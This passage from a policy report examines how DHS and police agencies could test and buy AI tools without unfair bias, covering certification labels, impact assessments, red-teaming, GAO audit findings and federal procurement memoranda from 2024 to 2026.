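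NAIAC wanted agencies to publish their test plans and results even if they rejected the tool. An agency could skip its own test if another agency had already tested the tool under the same use policy and in substantially similar conditions. Those conditions would have to include the makeup of the population. If half the people scanned belonged to group B, the invented tool's overall false positive rate would be 2.5 percent instead of 1.6, which would exceed the 2 percent limit even with the same software.

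### Certification labels

Certification labels have the same weakness if they give only an overall score. A useful label on a data set or trained model would show where the data came from, which uses the certifier tested, and how the model performed for each group. An independent laboratory could issue the label, and the agency would rely on it when comparing bids. Vendors would presumably add the cost of certification to their prices, and small firms would have more trouble covering it.

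A DHS requirement could have effects beyond the department. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that federal purchasing partly shapes the market and may push the largest vendors toward better practices. A city police department might then get a labeled product even if it lacks the bargaining power to demand one.

But a label describes one version of a model at particular settings. A police force could buy a face recognition system certified at one match threshold and then run it at a lower, less equitable one. A label should therefore state the settings it covers and expire when the vendor retrains the model. A simple "certified" mark would be worse than no label if the agency skipped its own tests because of it.

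### Impact assessments

An agency should do an impact assessment during planning, while it can still decide not to buy anything. The office that wants the tool knows the most about how it would be used, but has an interest in a favorable answer, so a civil rights or privacy office should review the draft. The assessment should cover who the tool could harm, how those people could challenge a mistake, and what the agency would do if it bought nothing. One useful question on NAIAC's checklist is what police will do differently once they have the tool.

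The main burdens of review are staff time and delay, and an agency can reduce both by scrutinizing some products less than others. In their procedure, Cabreros and colleagues first determine whether an algorithm poses any risk to fairness, because one that doesn't inform decisions about individuals may not need this kind of review. Police should apply that test cautiously, because a forecast of where to patrol is about places but still affects who gets stopped.

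An assessment written after the agency has chosen a vendor is likely to justify the choice. *Equitable AI in Government* (2025) similarly warns that officials can avoid scrutiny of cuts to public services by presenting them as the impartial result of data. Naming the official who accepts each risk would make scrutiny harder to avoid, if someone else has the authority to stop the purchase.

### Continuous red-teaming

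Red-teaming looks for failures that routine statistics miss. A team testing a risk score could change only a person's address and see whether the score moved. It could test face recognition with poor lighting, old photographs and lower thresholds. It could also check whether someone had tampered with the training data to plant bias, a risk Yeung warned about in 2018. The team should produce a list of failures that the vendor can reproduce and fix.

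The work would begin before the agency accepts the system and continue after deployment, especially after updates. It requires skilled people who answer to neither the vendor nor the office that bought the tool. It also requires access to the software, which the agency has to secure in the contract because the vendor could otherwise treat probing as a breach of the license.

A team with a background in computer security may only look for ways to hack the tool and never examine whether it treats groups differently. An agency can avoid this by including specific bias tests in the team's instructions. It also needs to give the vendor a deadline for repairs and keep the right to switch off the tool if the vendor misses that deadline.

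## How the report was received and what agencies have done since

The RAND report seems to have attracted little attention. Only one scholarly paper appears to cite it, and no agency appears to have credited it for a policy. Federal agencies later adopted rules that resemble some of its proposals, but other groups were urging similar measures in 2021, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the report influenced the rules.

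### The one known citation

Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, cite the report once, as one of four works that illustrate standard ways to identify, remove or manage statistical bias. Another of the four is Ensign and colleagues' proof about runaway feedback loops. Ziosi and Pruss don't discuss the report's five steps or proposed actions.

Many critics have objected to this kind of work because the bias in police records comes from unequal policing in an unequal society, so treating it as a technical fault is a mistake. In their view, checking whether the algorithm's predictions match the recorded outcomes does not address the problem.

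### What people in Chicago made of the same evidence

In 2022, researchers at the University of Chicago published an algorithm that forecasts where and when crime will occur in the city. They modeled arrests separately to see how police responded to crime in different places. When crime rose in wealthier neighborhoods, arrests rose there but fell in poorer neighborhoods, even though crime in the poorer neighborhoods did not fall. The researchers suggested that the police were short of resources and prioritized wealthy areas, and they recommended moving patrols to where the need was greatest. No police department was using the algorithm when Ziosi and Pruss wrote about it.

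Ziosi interviewed 18 people, most of them from the Chicago area. Seven came from community organizations, six were researchers and five came from the public sector, including two police officers. She asked them what bias in such a tool means, where it comes from and how to address it.

Three of the researchers, including one of the tool's developers, saw a problem in how police are allocated. One of them said that poor neighborhoods get both too much policing and too little, and that residents facing violence ask for more officers. But that researcher thought an algorithm was an inefficient way to reach that conclusion, and the developer didn't want police to use the tool directly to assign patrols. One police officer denied that there was any bias to correct. He said that police went where the data showed crime, and he wanted them to try the new algorithm.

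People from community organizations drew other conclusions. One wanted police to stop using such tools, arguing that a system built on biased data can't be neutral. Others wanted to deal with poverty and segregation instead, and one compared the present system to a hospital with only an emergency room. A group of researchers had worked with victims of police violence to build a classifier that predicts police misconduct from residents' complaints.

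The interviews covered eighteen people, many of them found by referral, so they can't show how common each view is. Ziosi and Pruss also openly oppose developing tools like this one, and think that a response centered on affected communities would leave no room for such tools. But the interviews do reveal a difficulty in writing the DHS-wide standard for measuring bias that RAND proposes, because the standard has to specify which direction of error is harmful. If patrols protect people, the harm in Chicago falls on poor neighborhoods where police respond too little to crime, but if patrols mainly bring searches and arrests, the harm comes from sending more of them. People who accept all the numbers in the Chicago study could therefore still disagree about which neighborhoods the police were treating badly.

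### Whether the objection applies to the RAND report

Ziosi and Pruss group the report with work on statistical bias, a narrower description than its title gives. Yeung and his co-authors wrote about systemic bias. They started from the concern that biased software can worsen inequities in society, and they looked at the buyer's decisions as well as the model. RAND has since posted Neil and Zanger-Tishler's review of bias in arrest data on its website.

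The objection has more force against the remedies. An agency could carry out all seven proposed actions without changing where its officers patrol or whom they arrest. If the heavy policing of one neighborhood is itself unjust, a well-tested forecast may only make that policing more efficient. A paper about purchasing can hardly reform the police, but the impact assessment and full accounting of costs it proposes could help an agency recognize a purchase that would make matters worse. They would help only if the agency counted heavier policing as a possible harm and was willing to act on what it found.

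### Who decides whether to adopt a tool

The ACLU (2021) argued that the people a tool affects should take part in decisions such as what counts as a cost. It was commenting on a draft of NIST's guidance on bias, not on the RAND report. The draft recommended engaging "stakeholders", a term it used mostly for experts and end users. The ACLU pointed out that the end user of a risk score may be a judge, while the defendant is the one whose liberty is at stake. It asked NIST to involve affected communities throughout a tool's life, starting with the decision about whether an agency should use it at all.

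Some of the ACLU's other recommendations overlap with RAND's. The ACLU wanted standards for audits and impact assessments, and it wanted the cost of a system to include oversight, safeguards against bias and compensation for people it misjudges. It also asked NIST to mark the points at which developers can abandon a tool, and to seek to improve institutions before adding AI to them. It argued that agencies often adopt AI because the public already sees their human decisions as biased, and that adding AI to a broken system can amplify the bias. In the final version of its guidance, NIST acknowledges that current remedies don't do enough to connect technical practices with society's values.

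In a DHS purchase, this consultation would have to happen during planning, since the later steps assume that the agency will buy something. The agency would need to decide who speaks for a community and whether an objection is binding. One Chicago interviewee, from a community association, said that many older Black residents want more police because they do not know of any alternative. So a panel of residents might approve a tool that activists from the same neighborhood reject.

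National guidance has begun to draw on a wider group of people. The task force behind the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) includes civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people as well as police executives and AI developers. However, they advise on AI in general rather than on particular purchases. RAND's 2026 taxonomy of AI tools for the same council calls for independent testing, but such testing checks the vendor more than the decision to buy.

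A common reply is that rejecting a tool leaves decisions to people, who are also biased. One of the Chicago researchers observed that people give too much weight to old criminal records, whereas an algorithm could give a record less weight as it ages. Software can also be easier to challenge. Brookings points out that Loomis could contest the use of gender in his risk score because he knew the score used it. A defendant is less likely to learn what a judge privately assumes about men.

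This is a good argument against treating an agency without software as neutral, but a weaker one for buying the software, because officers still make their own judgments and the tool can change those judgments. GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2024), an audit of DHS, cites a finding by Chicago's inspector general that some officers had partly justified stopping people or patting them down by pointing to frequent gunshot-detector alerts in the area. An agency should therefore compare officers who have the tool with officers who don't, rather than compare the algorithm with a person.

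### What auditors found at DHS

GAO's December 2024 audit covered Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service, which together employ about 98 percent of DHS's law enforcement officers. The agencies reported that in fiscal year 2023 they could use more than 20 types of technology in public spaces without a warrant, including license plate readers, drones and cameras mounted on poles. The audit excluded airports and border crossings, so it didn't examine CBP's use of face recognition on travelers.

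At the time, DHS was writing policies on bias in AI. It planned to test tools during development and after deployment, train employees, and set up a test bed for independent assessments by the end of 2024. GAO thought it was too soon to judge these efforts. A 2023 DHS policy statement had already ruled out AI decisions based on "inappropriate consideration" of race, ethnicity and other characteristics. Without a standard for measuring bias, an agency would have trouble deciding when considering these characteristics was inappropriate.

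DHS had no requirement to assess other surveillance technology for bias, and no plans to create one. Its agencies could ask the department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties for advice but didn't have to, and the office's officials said they didn't know all the technologies in use. The office had not carried out a full civil rights impact assessment in a decade. A framework that covers only machine learning would not fully close this gap, because an agency can also treat a community unfairly through where it puts ordinary cameras.

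DHS's experience with privacy suggests that making impact assessments compulsory wouldn't be enough. Every technology GAO reviewed had a privacy assessment, but most of the agencies' instructions to staff omitted at least one of the six privacy protections GAO checked for, and CBP's policy on pole cameras omitted all six. A single ICE assessment covered six kinds of equipment, from drones to license plate readers, which would make it hard for an officer to learn from it how to use any of them. A bias assessment could also have little effect on daily work unless someone turned its findings into rules for officers.

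GAO made five recommendations. Two were for the civil rights office to develop procedures for assessing bias before agencies use a technology, and to apply them to technology already in use. The other three were for each agency to cover the privacy protections in its policies. DHS agreed to all five. In June 2025 it asked GAO to close the two on bias because it had sent layoff notices to the civil rights office's employees. GAO refused, noting that the law provides for the officer who heads that office. GAO lists all five recommendations as open.

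The department's inspector general found that the AI policies were incomplete too. The civil rights office had drafted but not finalized a framework for assessing AI risks, and it had no formal process for ongoing oversight, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Congress had told DHS in 2022 to issue policies that give "full consideration" to AI's effects on civil rights, Just Security notes. Cutting the office's staff doesn't remove that obligation, because it is in a statute.

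### Tools that DHS uses without buying them

CBP, ICE and the Secret Service all told GAO that they search or view data from license plate readers owned by others. CBP and ICE subscribe to a private company's service, which CBP has said gives its officers access to plate records from across the country. The Secret Service has an agreement with the Washington, D.C., police that lets it direct where they place gunshot detectors.

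RAND's five steps fit these arrangements poorly. When CBP buys a subscription, it could ask the company for error rates and a description of its data. But others decide where the cameras go and can move them after CBP has finished its tests. If a city's police put most of their cameras in a few neighborhoods, federal agents who search the data will find drivers from those neighborhoods more often, however accurate the cameras are. An agreement with another police force may involve no bids, vendor or delivery. The federal agency may then control little besides how its own staff search the data and use the results.

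The Secret Service argued that outside parties were responsible for following privacy principles in the systems they managed, but GAO replied that an agency remains responsible for how its own employees use those systems. The same reasoning should apply to bias, and an agency could act on it by logging each search and its outcome. The audit counted only access under a formal agreement, so it would have missed an officer informally asking a colleague in another force to run a search.

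### Federal purchasing rules since 2024

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-24-18, set federal purchasing rules that came close to some of RAND's proposals. When an agency bought AI that affected people's rights, the contract had to give the agency enough access and time to test the system under real conditions, or require the vendor to report such tests regularly. The agency had to use its own data for independent tests and keep those data from the vendor where practicable. The contract could not stop the agency from disclosing the results. Where appropriate, the vendor also had to supply test results on discrimination between demographic groups. For face recognition, OMB advised agencies to seek reliable accuracy across groups, an adjustable match threshold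 and detailed logs.

Some of these requirements were loose. Agencies had to "consider" whether they needed performance figures for each group, and they could decide when discrimination testing was appropriate. The memorandum also didn't apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems. It was in force too briefly for anyone to tell whether it worked. Contracts for AI that affected rights or safety had to comply by December 2024, but for other AI the rules covered only solicitations and contract extensions from late March 2025 onward. OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025.

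The White House (2025) announced two new memoranda that month, one on using AI and one on buying it. It blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes for slow adoption. The purchasing memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, still appears to be in force. Its scope is similar to M-24-18's. It covers software bought mainly for its AI, but not an ordinary word processor that suggests text.

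The treatment of bias changed more. According to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), the new memorandum on AI use omits earlier duties to assess AI's effect on equity, mitigate algorithmic discrimination, and notify people harmed by a decision. M-24-18 had called for information from vendors partly so that agencies could meet such duties, and its own terms on discrimination testing lapsed when OMB rescinded it.

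Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasizes what the new memoranda kept from earlier policy. Biometric identification counts as "high-impact" AI, and agencies had until April 2026 to make their high-impact systems comply with the rules or shut them down. They must also disclose any exemptions they grant. One goal of the memoranda is still to "mitigate any unlawful discrimination", according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. That goal is narrower than the old one, because unequal error rates aren't always unlawful. A DHS buyer can still write error rates by group into a contract, but is under less outside pressure to do so.

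In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across the government, drafted a contract clause containing "unbiased AI principles", though "bias" here meant something different from what it meant in the RAND report. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had serious objections to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA then issued a version for new contracts ahead of formal rulemaking. This version included some changes that industry groups had requested and was due to take effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

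The same month, the Pentagon issued guidance to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Those phrases suggest a concern that a model's answers may be politically slanted. A face recognition system could be ideologically neutral and still misidentify Black people more often than white people.
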